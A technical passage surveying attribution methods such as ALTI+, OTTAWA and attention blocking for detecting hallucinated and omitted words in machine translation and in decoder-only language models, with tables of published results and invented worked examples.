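Measuring only the first 15 tokens would matter if hallucinating models began by using the source and neglected it later. This probably explains little of the conflict with the natural German-English results, because the most common hallucination there, the sentence about friendly staff, is shorter than 15 tokens anyway. (The limit of 10 target tokens applied only to the classifier, so it played no part in the higher total.)

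*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* later applied the same three kinds of alteration to translation from English into 31 languages, but it used ALTI+ only on natural hallucinations, so it did not run the missing experiment. Human annotators confirmed that more than 85% of the hallucinations detected by the study's BLEU filters contained content detached from the source, which somewhat supports Xu and colleagues' use of similar filters. The study also found that altered sources almost never caused hallucinations in high-resource languages, so the behaviour of Xu and colleagues' smaller model may not be typical of larger multilingual ones.

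For natural hallucinations, the ALTI+ results are better evidence about the total source contribution than Xu and colleagues' experiment, which measured the total only with altered sources. Their classifier's high AUC on natural text is evidence for staticity, but doesn't show whether the total is low. Both groups released their annotated translations and the models that produced them, so someone could compute LRP totals, ALTI+ totals and staticity on the same natural hallucinations.

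## Finding hallucinated words and omissions, and choosing a better translation

A single score can flag a suspicious translation, but a reviewer still has to find the error. The rows and columns of the contribution matrix can help locate hallucinated words and omitted source words. When a translation is bad, source contribution can also help select a better one from several new attempts.

### Omissions

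Averaging over output tokens can't reveal an omission, because a source word that the model skipped has no output token. In HalOmi, Dale and colleagues therefore introduced a transposed version of ALTI+. It sums the matrix by column instead of by row, which gives each source token's contribution to the whole translation, and then averages these totals over the source tokens.

Suppose a model translates the German "sehr gutes Hotel" (very good hotel) as "A good hotel". The numbers are invented.

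| Output token | sehr | gutes | Hotel | Prefix | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| good | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| hotel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Column total | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.05 | | |

Every output token has a source contribution of at least 0.70, so nothing in the rows is suspicious. But "sehr" contributed only 0.20 to the whole translation, about a fifth as much as either of the other words. (A column total isn't a share, so it can exceed 1.)

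The average of the column totals is 0.73, exactly the same as the average source contribution. Both averages add up the same nine numbers and divide by three, so only the individual columns reveal this omission. In general, let $C_{tj}$ be the contribution of source token $j$ to output token $t$, and $\bar s$ the average source contribution. For $J$ source tokens and $T$ output tokens, the transposed score is

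$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_{tj}=\frac{T}{J}\,\bar s$$

The transposed sentence score is therefore the ordinary source contribution multiplied by the length of the translation relative to the source. Dale and colleagues' examples fit this formula. "Kemet", which the model copied unchanged, scores 0.69 on both measures. In another example, the model translated the first of two sentences about the discovery of a tomb and dropped the second. The source contribution is an unremarkable 0.56, but the transposed score is 0.29 because the translation is about half as long as the source.

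Dale and colleagues tested omission detection on the HalOmi translations that contain no hallucinations, and repeated the test on translations they had produced by weakening cross-attention.

| Detector | Natural omissions | Cross-attention scaled by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI+, transposed | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Attention-based detector | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| XNLI | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LaBSE | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| COMET-QE | 0.59 | 0.58 |
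| Seq-Logprob | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ALTI+ | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Transposed ALTI+ is the best of these detectors on natural omissions, while ordinary source contribution does slightly worse than guessing. Source contribution may do badly because it falls as a translation gets longer, so a translation that stops early tends to have a higher average. As with hallucinations, a different detector does best on the artificial data, in this case XNLI.

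The formula suggests that much of the 0.77 could come from length alone. Dale and colleagues did not test the length ratio on its own. Computing the ratio requires no access to the model, so it is worth checking that transposed ALTI+ does better than the ratio before using it. Normal translation length also varies between languages, so each translation direction needs its own threshold.

The individual English-to-Spanish scores show where the method fails. A threshold of 0.4 would catch the missing sentence about the tomb and the translation of "Good point, I just assumed that they are the same thing" as "Well, I assumed they were the same" (0.39). But it would miss the omission of "in a way" from "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public" (0.61), and it would wrongly flag "My God" as a translation of "Jeez" (0.36). Extra words can also hide missing ones. "See you later,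 friend" scores 1.02 as a translation of "Bye" because it is much longer than the source.

### Scoring individual words

To detect hallucinated words, Dale and colleagues scored each output token in four ways:

- Its total source contribution.
- The largest single source entry in its row. A total of 0.6 could come mostly from one source word or from 20 words that contribute 0.03 each, and only the first case suggests that the model was translating a particular word.
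- Its log-probability.
- Its contrastive log-probability, which compares the token's log-probability with what it would be if the source were empty:

$$\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},\varnothing)$$

Suppose a model adds "of Representatives" to a mention of the House, and gives "Representatives" a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.88 without it. The log-probability is high, at −0.11, but the contrastive score is only 0.02 because the source made almost no difference. A correct surname with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.0001 has a lower log-probability, −0.51, but a much higher contrastive score, 8.7. The weakness of the contrastive score is that a correct "of" that is predictable from the previous word also scores near zero, just as it can have a low source contribution.

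To find omissions, the same methods score source words instead. ALTI+ uses the matrix columns, and log-probability requires running the model from the translation back to the source. A word made of several tokens gets the worst of their scores.

In *OTTAWA*, Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024) list the average ROC AUC for the better version of each method. They also give results for their own word aligner, OTTAWA, which doesn't need the translation model.

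| Method | Hallucinated words, high-resource | Low-resource | All directions | Omitted words, high-resource | Low-resource | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+, total contribution | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Log-probability | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| OTTAWA | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

ALTI+ is clearly better than log-probability at finding hallucinated words, especially in high-resource languages. Dale and colleagues report that it is also better at finding omitted words, but the difference is too small to show in the rounded averages. In high-resource directions, contrastive log-probability detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability did.

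These results reverse the sentence-level ranking, where Seq-Logprob did better than ALTI+ on hallucinations. One likely reason is that long hallucinations count for more when every word is a separate test case. If a dataset has ten translations with one hallucinated word each and one fully hallucinated translation of 20 words, two thirds of the hallucinated words come from the last one. Full hallucinations are the errors that ALTI+ detects best, so an AUC of 0.87 doesn't mean that it can reliably find one hallucinated word in an otherwise good sentence.

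Unlike a row of the ALTI+ matrix, log-probability also depends on which word the model chose. This may be partly why the two complement each other. Dale and colleagues found that combining the scores in a logistic regression, with a weight for each score learned from labelled words, worked noticeably better than any single score for both tasks. They used the same weights for all languages and kept all the words of a sentence in either the training data or the test data.

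The two kinds of score also produce errors in different places. Log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model has many plausible options. ALTI+ tends to flag the ends of words, because the first pieces of a word often determine the last one. Scoring each word by its worst token makes this worse, since a correct name can look hallucinated because of its final piece. Scoring a word by its first piece might help, although Dale and colleagues did not report trying it.

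### Hallucinated or mistranslated?

A row of the matrix can also help distinguish a hallucinated word from a mistranslated one. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced the NLLB-200 model, used ALTI+ to examine toxic words in translations of harmless sentences. The word "idiots" had a source contribution of 0.35 and matched nothing in the source, so the study classed it as hallucinated. In another translation, the last word of "pain in the ass" had a source contribution of 0.20 and depended mostly on the three words before it. A third toxic word corresponded to a source word meaning "claw", so it was a mistranslation.

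A few clear examples don't show that source contribution detects toxic words in general. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) applied ALTI+ to translations into 164 languages and examined the output words that aligned with a descriptive term in the source. The average source contribution was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the others, a difference too small to help flag individual words. The small difference is unsurprising, because a toxic word that aligns with a source word is more likely to be a mistranslation than a hallucination, and the model can use the source heavily while mistranslating it.

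### OTTAWA: aligning words to nothing

OTTAWA looks for words in the translation that match nothing in the source, and words in the source that match nothing in the translation. Most word aligners are poorly suited to this because they assume that the translation is correct. If a model translates "cat" as "dog", these aligners will usually align the two. Huang and colleagues therefore add a null word that can match any number of real words.

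1. Compute a vector for every source and target word with LaBSE, and the cosine distance between every source word and every target word.
2. Add the null word to the source. Its distance to every target word is the median of all the distances from step 1, or slightly more if no vector could be that close to all of them.
3. Solve an optimal transport problem. Each of the $n$ target words has a mass of $1/n$ and must send all of it to the source side. Each of the $m$ real source words can receive at most $1/m$, while the null word can receive any amount.
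4. Combine the mass that went to the null word with the proportion of words left unaligned.

Most pairs of words in a sentence and its translation are unrelated, so the median is roughly the distance between two unrelated words. A target word tends to go to the null word if the source words still available are no closer than that. To find omissions, the aligner adds the null word to the target instead. (The printed formula for the proportion in step 4 counts aligned words, although the text describes unaligned ones, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the released code.)

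On HalOmi, OTTAWA scored 0.79 for detecting hallucinations at the sentence level, the same as Seq-Logprob. It also scored 0.79 for omissions, compared with 0.77 for transposed ALTI+ and 0.74 for BLASER-QE. Huang and colleagues report 0.72 for LaBSE's sentence similarity on omissions, but Dale and colleagues reported 0.64, so the ranking of the external detectors on this task is less certain than it appears in either table.

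The null word helped with hallucinations but not with omissions. Standard optimal transport on the same LaBSE vectors scored 0.72 for hallucinations and also 0.79 for omissions. Huang and colleagues explain that many omissions in HalOmi are translations that stop early, and the words they do contain still align correctly. This explanation also makes it more plausible that transposed ALTI+ succeeds largely because it depends on length.

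OTTAWA's two scores distinguish hallucinations from omissions. In high-resource languages, the hallucination score was the higher of the two for most hallucinations, and the omission score was higher for most omissions, while LaBSE similarity was low for both. OTTAWA's main weakness is low-resource languages, where its sentence-level score for detecting hallucinations fell from 0.91 to 0.67.

### Later word-level detectors

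Partial errors are a problem for sentence scores in general. On HalOmi, *M^2PO* (2025) found that two quality estimation models and log-probability have a "zone of uncertainty" for translations that preserve some but not all of the source. Word-level detection is more useful for these translations. It also suits large language models, whose additions are often short and fluent, as Vasileva and Sim found.

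Recent aligners handle whole documents. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, start by scoring each word as one minus its highest cosine similarity to any word in the other text. In a long document, an unsupported word may happen to resemble a word several paragraphs away. Their method, CTFAlign, avoids some of these false matches by dividing the table of similarities into large blocks, discarding the blocks that don't match, and repeating the process with smaller blocks.

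They tested it on translations from a 2024 competition in which professional translators had marked additions and omissions.

| Documents | Omissions, simple score | Omissions, CTFAlign | Additions, simple score | Additions, CTFAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Japanese-Chinese | 0.733 | 0.788 | 0.763 | 0.771 |

These AUC scores aren't comparable with those on HalOmi, which come from different systems and shorter texts. But they show that a detector can find many added and missing words in the output of current systems without using the translation model's internals.

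*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from inside translation models on errors of all kinds, but did not test ALTI+. The entropy of attention weights performed close to chance. The best internal score was how much a token's log-probability varied over ten runs with dropout left on. (Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training.) On Italian and Dutch translations by a larger NLLB model, this score had an average precision of 0.26, where guessing would give 0.17. (Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall.) The best trained detector reached 0.33. One human editor's corrections predicted those of other editors with an average precision of only 0.28, so disagreement between editors limits how well any word-level detector can score on such data.

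Other researchers train a language model to list the errors directly. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B to output each error's text, category and severity, and to mark omissions in the source. Quoting the error isn't always enough to locate it, since 21% of the marked errors in one English-German dataset consist of text that occurs more than once. The competition it was submitted to did not score omissions, so the results don't show how well the system finds them.

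More training data is now available. HalOmi has fewer than 200 translations per direction, whereas *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues) provides 350,959 samples with marked hallucinations in 38 language pairs. Testing ALTI+ on such a dataset also requires the model that produced the translations.

### Choosing among ten new translations

Once a detector has flagged a translation, the system can try again. Guerreiro and colleagues proposed a method called DeHallucinator, which generates several alternatives and lets COMET-QE choose one. In their German-English study, Dale and colleagues replaced COMET-QE with ALTI+, so that the whole procedure needs only the translation model:

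1. Flag a translation with low source contribution.
2. Switch dropout on and translate the source ten times. The random changes to the network produce different translations.
3. Measure the average source contribution of each candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest value.

Dropout produced better candidates than ordinary beam search, random sampling or versions of beam search designed for variety. Quality was still rising at ten candidates, so generating more may be worthwhile when quality matters more than compute.

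For the human evaluation, Dale and colleagues drew 200 source sentences from the annotated German-English data, chosen to resemble the mix that a good detector flags. Three annotators judged each translation without knowing which method had chosen it, and the majority label counted. The last column is the remainder.

| Translation | Correct | Hallucinated | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 53% | 27% |
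| Chosen by ALTI+ | 49% | 22% | 29% |
| Chosen by COMET-QE | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Chosen by LaBSE | 56% | 16% | 28% |

ALTI+ reduced hallucinations as much as COMET-QE did, and the two did not differ significantly in correct translations (p = 0.12). LaBSE was significantly better than ALTI+ on both measures. ALTI+ is therefore mainly useful for languages that LaBSE and COMET-QE don't cover well, though the evaluation included only German-English.

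The evaluation has no control that picks one of the ten candidates at random. More than half of the original translations were hallucinations, so almost any new attempt had a good chance of being better. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate from 53% to 22% probably comes from translating again rather than from choosing well among the candidates.

An automatic evaluation shows where ALTI+ chooses badly. It scored the translations chosen for 150 sentences of each type with COMET, where higher scores are better.

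| Original translation | No change | ALTI+ | COMET-QE | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached hallucination | −1.23 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Strongly detached hallucination | −0.97 | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Other error | −0.59 | −0.39 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| Correct | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

ALTI+ did slightly better than COMET-QE when the original translation was fully detached, even though COMET and COMET-QE are closely related. It did much worse than COMET-QE on other errors, and it made correct translations slightly worse on average. A system that uses ALTI+ this way should therefore leave unflagged translations unchanged.

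Source contribution separates candidate translations that depend on the source from those that don't. When all ten candidates depend on it, the remaining differences in source contribution have little to do with quality. For example, a wrong date can depend on the source as much as the right one.

Choosing the candidate with the highest average source contribution may even favour omissions. Suppose one candidate translates all of a 12-token source in 12 tokens, with an average of 0.58, and another drops a clause and has 8 tokens, with an average of 0.62. Ranking by ALTI+ would put the incomplete one first. Their transposed scores are 0.58 and 0.41, so a system could reject candidates with an unusually low transposed score before comparing the rest. Dale and colleagues did not test this, and comparing the candidates' lengths might work just as well.

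## Applying the analysis to decoder-only language models

In an encoder-decoder model, source information enters the decoder through cross-attention, where ALTI+ separates it from the target prefix. A decoder-only language model has no cross-attention. Its single stack of self-attention layers processes the instruction, any example translations, the source sentence and the target prefix as one sequence. LRP and ALTI can still give every earlier token a share of a prediction, but the analyst has to decide which tokens count as source.

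### Dividing a prompt into parts

Some tokens don't clearly belong to the instruction, the source or the target prefix. A typical prompt puts "German:" before the source and "English:" where the translation should begin. These labels can matter a lot. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "indicator heads", which attend mainly to language names and colons. The last colon is especially important because the model predicts the first word of the translation from that position, where the residual connection carries the colon's vector. An analyst could reasonably assign this colon to any of the three parts, and should report the choice.

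Computing the source share also takes more work. ALTI+ can skip a translation model's encoder because the encoder's only input is the source. In a prompt, the source usually follows the examples, so the vectors at its positions already contain information from them. If such a vector is 70% source and 30% examples, and a later position takes half of its content from that vector, the source contributes 35% of the later position's content and the examples contribute 15%.

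The shares of all the parts still sum to one, so adding a part to the prompt leaves less for the others. Suppose a prompt has a 10-token instruction, a 20-token source and 10 tokens of prefix. Each source or prefix token contributes 3 units and each instruction token contributes 1, which makes 100 units in total. Now add five examples of 40 tokens each, and let each of their tokens contribute only half a unit. The model produces exactly the same translation. (The numbers are invented.)

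| Prompt | Instruction | Examples | Source | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.10 | none | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Five examples | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ten examples | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.4 would accept the translation without examples and flag the same translation when the prompt includes five. Dividing the source share by the sum of the source and prefix shares gives 0.67 in every row, which avoids this inconsistency, but the ratio could miss copying. If the model copied an example, the source and prefix shares could both fall to almost nothing while their ratio stayed the same. Comparing translations made with the same prompt format and with examples of similar length is safer.

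Attention weights have the same problem. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which translates speech while the speaker is still talking, uses the eight attention heads of a Gemma model that best match target words to source words. In a test on 78 texts, 17% of the attention went to source tokens and 81% went to other positions in the prompt.

### Which parts contribute most?

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI to translation prompts with five examples. They divided the context into twelve parts: the source and target sides of each example, the source sentence, and the target prefix. For each part, they summed the corresponding columns of the contribution matrix and averaged the result over the generated tokens.

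The study compared four models with 7 billion parameters. Llama-2 is a general language model. Tower is Llama-2 after further training on 20 billion tokens, a third of them from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). Tower-Mono is Llama-2 after the same amount of further training without parallel text, and TowerInstruct is Tower fine-tuned on translation instructions. The study tested translation between English and both German and Russian, in each direction, with over 1,000 sentences per direction. It excluded examples whose prompt and translation together exceeded 400 tokens, because ALTI needs so much memory on models of this size.

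Some results match those for encoder-decoder models. The prefix contributed more as it grew, and the source contributed less near the end of the translation. The source share was higher for translation into English than from English.

Training on parallel text reduced the contribution of the examples in the prompt. They contributed much more in Llama-2 than in Tower. In Tower-Mono, which differs from Tower only in the kind of text it was trained on, their contribution was similar to that in Llama-2. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that a model trained on translations has less need to learn the task from the prompt.

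In every model and direction, the source side of an example contributed more than its target side. Length and position may explain much of this result, so it doesn't by itself show that models learn more from the source sides. A part's contribution is a sum over its tokens, so longer parts tend to have larger contributions, and Llama-2's vocabulary generally splits German into more tokens than English. When Tower translated from German, the source side of every example outranked the target side of every example. When it translated into German, the ranking alternated: the first example's source side, then its target side, then the second example's source side, and so on. These rankings would be expected if German text gained from its length and earlier text gained from its position. Dividing each part's contribution by its number of tokens would help test this explanation.

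### The bias towards earlier examples

Earlier examples contributed more than later ones, even though Zaranis and colleagues had shuffled them. In the two models not trained on parallel data, the first example contributed the most in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The bias was weaker in Tower and TowerInstruct but still far above chance.

Two further tests show that position isn't the only factor. In the first, a task description placed before the examples contributed very little, though it was only one line long, which would keep its total low. In the second, the last example was a copy of the test sentence with its correct translation, so the model could have copied the answer. This greatly reduced the bias, especially in Tower and TowerInstruct. In Llama-2 and Tower-Mono, the first example still contributed the most much more often than expected by chance.

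Some of the bias probably comes from the architecture. In a decoder-only model, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. Take three positions and two layers, ignore the residual connections, and let every position spread its attention evenly over everything it can read. In the first layer, the second position takes half of its content from the first, and the third position takes a third from each. In the second layer, the third position again reads all three equally. Multiplying the layers gives the first token

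$$\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=0.61$$

of the third position's content. The second token gets 0.28 and the third gets 0.11, although no head preferred any of them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that this restriction on attention favours early positions in deep networks.

Early tokens may really have more influence, so the bias is not necessarily a measurement error. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes residual connections in its calculation and finds that contributions often form a U shape, with more at both ends of the sequence. The calculation closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Even so, a large share for the first example doesn't show that its content was especially useful. Replacing that example with another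 and checking whether the translation changes would be a more direct test.

### Does a low source share reveal hallucinations?

The clearest cases are translations in which the model copied an example. Tower received a German sentence about Marathon Plus tyres and output a sentence about two beautiful parks, which was word for word the translation given in the first example. The source contributed only about a quarter as much as that example, and its contribution fell during the translation while the example's rose steeply. Llama-2 translated the same sentence acceptably, and its contributions followed the usual pattern.

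A low source share in the first few words is a less reliable sign. In another case, both models began translating a sentence about being interested in a chair by relying mostly on the first example, which was similar. Llama-2 then relied more on the source and translated the sentence correctly, while Tower copied the example.

To test detection more systematically, Zaranis and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct label every translation. They report AUC only for the three combinations of model and translation direction with enough fully detached hallucinations, since the other 13 had five or fewer.

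| Model and direction | Fully detached hallucinations | AUC of low source share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, English to Russian | 23 | 52.3 |
| Tower, German to English | 11 | 97.3 |
| Tower, English to Russian | 10 | 88.7 |

These results are weak evidence that source share detects hallucinations in language models generally. The 88.7% is based on only 10 hallucinations, so its 95% margin of error is roughly 13 points, and no human checked the labels. The result for Llama-2 is close to chance, even though it has the most hallucinations of the three models.

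Zaranis and colleagues found that Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of examples in the prompt, while Llama-2's usually weren't. A low source share was especially good at detecting exact copies, but comparing the output with the examples is an easier way to find them. The results therefore don't show that source share would detect hallucinations when the prompt has no examples to copy.

### Ranking prompt parts with AttnLRP

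A share describes how a method divides up a prediction, whereas an effect is what happens when someone changes the input or the network, such as a fall in the probability of a word. The two can differ considerably, and more recent work on language models includes measurements of both.

The AttnLRP scores that Savoldi and colleagues computed for gender-neutral translation are closer to shares, because they are attributions obtained without changing the prompt, but they don't sum to one. For each prompt token, the method multiplies the token's vector by a gradient, discards the sign, and scales the results so that the largest is 1. It then ranks the parts of the prompt by how often their tokens are among the ten highest. For translations, the ranking leaves out the dominant source tokens, so it can't measure source contribution.

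Their model, Qwen 2.5 72B, also had to label each source sentence as "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it. For these labels, the ranking did include the source, but in about 4,000 correctly labelled cases, the task definition ranked far above everything else and the source hardly appeared. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that the model barely used the source to choose the label.

That conclusion is too strong, because the task definition is the same for every sentence and can't explain why some were correctly labelled as gendered and others as neutral. The source must have had a decisive effect. Savoldi and colleagues themselves offer a better explanation, that the model checks for words such as "he" or "her" and labels the sentence neutral if it finds none. The absence of such words can then determine the label, but an attribution method can't show this because it gives relevance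 only to words that are present.

### Changing what attention heads do

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) had models choose between translations that differ in a single word, such as a pronoun whose gender depends on an earlier sentence. They forced one attention head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word and measured how the models' accuracy changed.

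Testing every head in this way takes too much computation, so they first used gradients to estimate which changes would help and then tested the most promising 3%. The gradients were useful when averaged over a dataset, but they are a poor guide to a single translation because their sign could change as the attention increased.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, forcing one head to attend from the pronoun it was helping to predict to the matching source pronoun raised accuracy on German pronouns by 3.6 percentage points, from 83.1%. But some heads that already gave a lot of attention to relevant words had little effect. When Maka and colleagues reduced the attention two of these heads gave those words to 1%, accuracy did not fall significantly. They suggest that other heads perform the same function. Testing heads one at a time can miss an input's importance if no single head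 is essential for using it.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) also measured effects, but of information about the task. They gave models a prompt with five correct example translations and a corrupted prompt in which the translations were random sentences in the right language. While running the corrupted prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right next word rose. To identify the heads that determine the output language, they used a second kind of corrupted prompt, in which the translations were correct but in the wrong languages.

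Fewer than 1% of attention heads had a large effect, and mostly different heads handled meaning and language. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of each group let a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model translate without instructions or examples about as well as it did with an instruction. Switching off the heads for meaning damaged translation, and the model often repeated the source sentence when translating out of English. These repeated sentences would probably have a high source contribution.

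The method shows which heads carry the information that the task is translation and what the target language is. It doesn't measure how much a model uses the source, because the source sentence is the same in the correct and corrupted prompts.

### Measuring source use by blocking attention

Attention blocking is the most direct of these methods for studying source use. It keeps the source in the prompt but prevents the model from attending to it at chosen positions. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare decoder-only models with 1.3 billion parameters, some trained on documents placed next to their translations and others on the same documents separately.

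The procedure uses forced decoding on a fixed translation:

1. Put eight source sentences in the prompt, followed by their translations, and compute the loss on target sentences 4 to 8. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token.
2. Block attention from the positions that predict these target sentences to source sentences 4 to 8, in eight of the model's 24 layers, and compute the loss again.
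3. Repeat both steps with an unrelated source of the same length.
4. Subtract the increase with the unrelated source from the increase with the right one:

$$\text{effect}=\big(L^{\text{blocked}}_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{right}}\big)-\big(L^{\text{blocked}}_{\text{unrelated}}-L_{\text{unrelated}}\big)$$

The unrelated source is needed as a control because blocking disturbs the network even when the source is useless. If blocking raises the loss from 1.5 to 2.3 with the right source and from 2.6 to 2.7 with an unrelated one, the effect after subtracting this disturbance is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

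For English-French news, blocking the middle layers had an effect of 0.40 on French text and 0.54 on English text in the model trained on separate documents. In models with paired training, the effects were 0.62 to 0.73 on French and 0.87 to 0.95 on English. An effect of 0.40 means a token's probability falls by about a third, and an effect of 0.95 means it falls by about 60%.

The English-Swahili results show that the choice of layers can change the ranking. The last row is from a separate experiment, which measured how much the loss falls when source sentences 4 to 8 are added to a prompt with only the first three, minus the change with an unrelated source.

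| Intervention | Swahili text, separate training | Swahili text, paired training | English text, separate training | English text, paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block layers 1–8 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Block layers 9–16 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| Block layers 17–24 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Add source sentences 4–8 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.19 |

Blocking the middle layers suggests that the model with paired training depends more on the source, while blocking the last layers suggests the opposite. Adding the sentences doesn't require choosing layers, and it supports the first result. When only one group of layers is blocked, the model can still access the source in the remaining layers, or through the positions of earlier target sentences, which can still attend to it.

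When the source's effect is measured by how much blocking it raises the loss, adding examples to the prompt doesn't necessarily reduce that effect, because it isn't a share of a fixed total. In the invented example with 0.60 and 0.30, blocking the source could raise the loss by the same amount in both prompts. The effect would fall only if the added examples made the source less necessary for predicting the translation.

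Huang, Lu and colleagues compared models on existing translations and did not try to detect hallucinations. A program could detect them by scoring a model's own translation with and without access to the source. If the model had copied an example, blocking the source should hardly lower the translation's probability. The probability of many correct but predictable words would also change little, as with contrastive log-probability, so the method would need a baseline from good translations.

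## What low source contribution does and does not show about a failure

Vasileva and Sim summarise the usual reasoning behind ALTI+ as a detector: hallucinations are detached from the source, so sentences with minimal source contribution are likely to be hallucinations. To work as a detector, the score only has to rank bad translations below good ones. We would need much more evidence than the score provides to conclude that a bad translation with a low score went wrong because the model ignored the source, since that is a claim about what happened inside the model.

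### High and low scores on good and bad translations

Correct and wrong translations can both have high or low source contribution. The scores in this table are ALTI+ averages that Dale and colleagues report for English-Spanish sentences. The "into" example is a single word from a Spanish-English translation that Ferrando and colleagues analysed.

| Source contribution | Translation | Example |
|---|---|---|
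| High | Correct | The sentence about Larry Grayson (0.64) |
| High | Wrong | "Big guys" became a nonsense word (0.60) |
| Low | Correct | "Into", which depended on the earlier word "introducing" |
| Low | Wrong | A date and time stamp became a sentence about a social security bill (0.23) |

The sentence with the nonsense word scores well partly because the rest of it is mostly right. But even a single wrong word can have a high source contribution. The German word "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench. If a model translates it as "bank" when it refers to a park bench, the error comes from the source word. ALTI+ would give "bank" and "bench" the same score after the same prefix, because the score doesn't depend on which word the model chooses.

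A model can also use the wrong parts of the source. When Xu and colleagues misspelled the sentence about Republicans Abroad, each source token's contribution stayed almost the same across nearly all steps of the hallucinated output. Total source contribution in such hallucinations was slightly above normal, so the problem was which source tokens the model used and when.

Correct word endings and set phrases often have low source contribution. Whole sentences can also score low for harmless reasons. For example, a good translation into Zulu may score below a poor one into French because normal scores differ between translation directions. In everyday use, most translations flagged for low source contribution are probably false alarms, because hallucinations are rare.

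The date stamp is the kind of failure that best fits the idea of a neglected source. But Dale and colleagues point out that many severe errors occur on unusual inputs, such as typos, incomplete sentences and text that isn't a sentence. The source may have contributed little because the model had never learned to translate such text.

### Correlation, use and cause

Someone who reports a low score next to a bad translation may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

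- **Low scores go together with detached translations.** This needs human labels for natural translations, including good ones from the same model. The German-English data support it strongly for fully detached hallucinations.
- **The model made less use of the source than usual.** This needs evidence that the attribution method reflects what the model computes. It also needs a test of whether changing the source affects this translation less than it affects good ones.
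- **Low use of the source caused the error.** This needs an intervention. Increasing the flow of source information should correct the translation, and other changes of similar size should not.

Dale and colleagues' experiment with cross-attention is the best evidence that weak source information can cause errors. They multiplied the cross-attention output by 0.3, a value they chose so that the model's average confidence matched its confidence in human translations. The altered model produced more hallucinations and omissions. This shows that weak source information is enough to cause such errors, but not that it causes the ones that occur naturally. They did not test whether strengthening cross-attention during natural hallucinations would improve the translations.

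The error could also cause the low score. The most common hallucination in the German-English data is "The staff were very friendly and helpful." After "The staff were very friendly and", the next word is easy to predict without the source, so the sentence's later words would probably have low source contribution whatever made the model start it. A researcher could test this by using forced decoding to score the same English sentence with a German source that does praise the staff. If the score is nearly as low, the stock phrase mostly explains it.

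### Why the share can fall when the source still matters

Source and prefix contributions sum to one because the methods define them that way, so the source share can fall without any change in what the source contributes. Suppose that we could measure the two contributions in absolute units:

| | Source | Prefix | Source share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| The source contributes less | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
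| The prefix contributes more | 6 | 18 | 0.25 |

A detector would treat the last two predictions alike, but only one of them involves a loss of source information. ALTI+ does compute unscaled scores before dividing by their total, but these depend on the length of the output vector, so comparing them between predictions isn't straightforward.

Source contribution can also be low because the method discards negative evidence. Suppose that one source token adds 1 to the score of a hallucinated word, another subtracts 3, and the prefix adds 5, for a total of 3. LRP's positive-only rule ignores the −3 and gives the source a share of 1/6, or about 0.17. Yet removing the source would raise the word's score from 3 to 5. The model has used the source, which counts against the hallucination, but the prefix outweighs it. A low share can therefore result from either this failure or one in which the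 model ignores the source.

A low source contribution does not measure how the prediction would change if the source changed. Suppose a model translating from German has produced "The meeting is in". This prefix may contribute 70% of the next prediction because it makes a month or a place likely. The source contributes only 30%, but changing "Mai" to "Juni" in the German sentence would change the next word from "May" to "June".

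A 2018 method by Ma and colleagues trains a second decoder without access to the source and compares its predictions with those of the normal decoder. Voita and colleagues object that similar predictions don't prove that the normal decoder ignored the source. A word may be predictable from either the source or the target prefix, and the model may still have used both.

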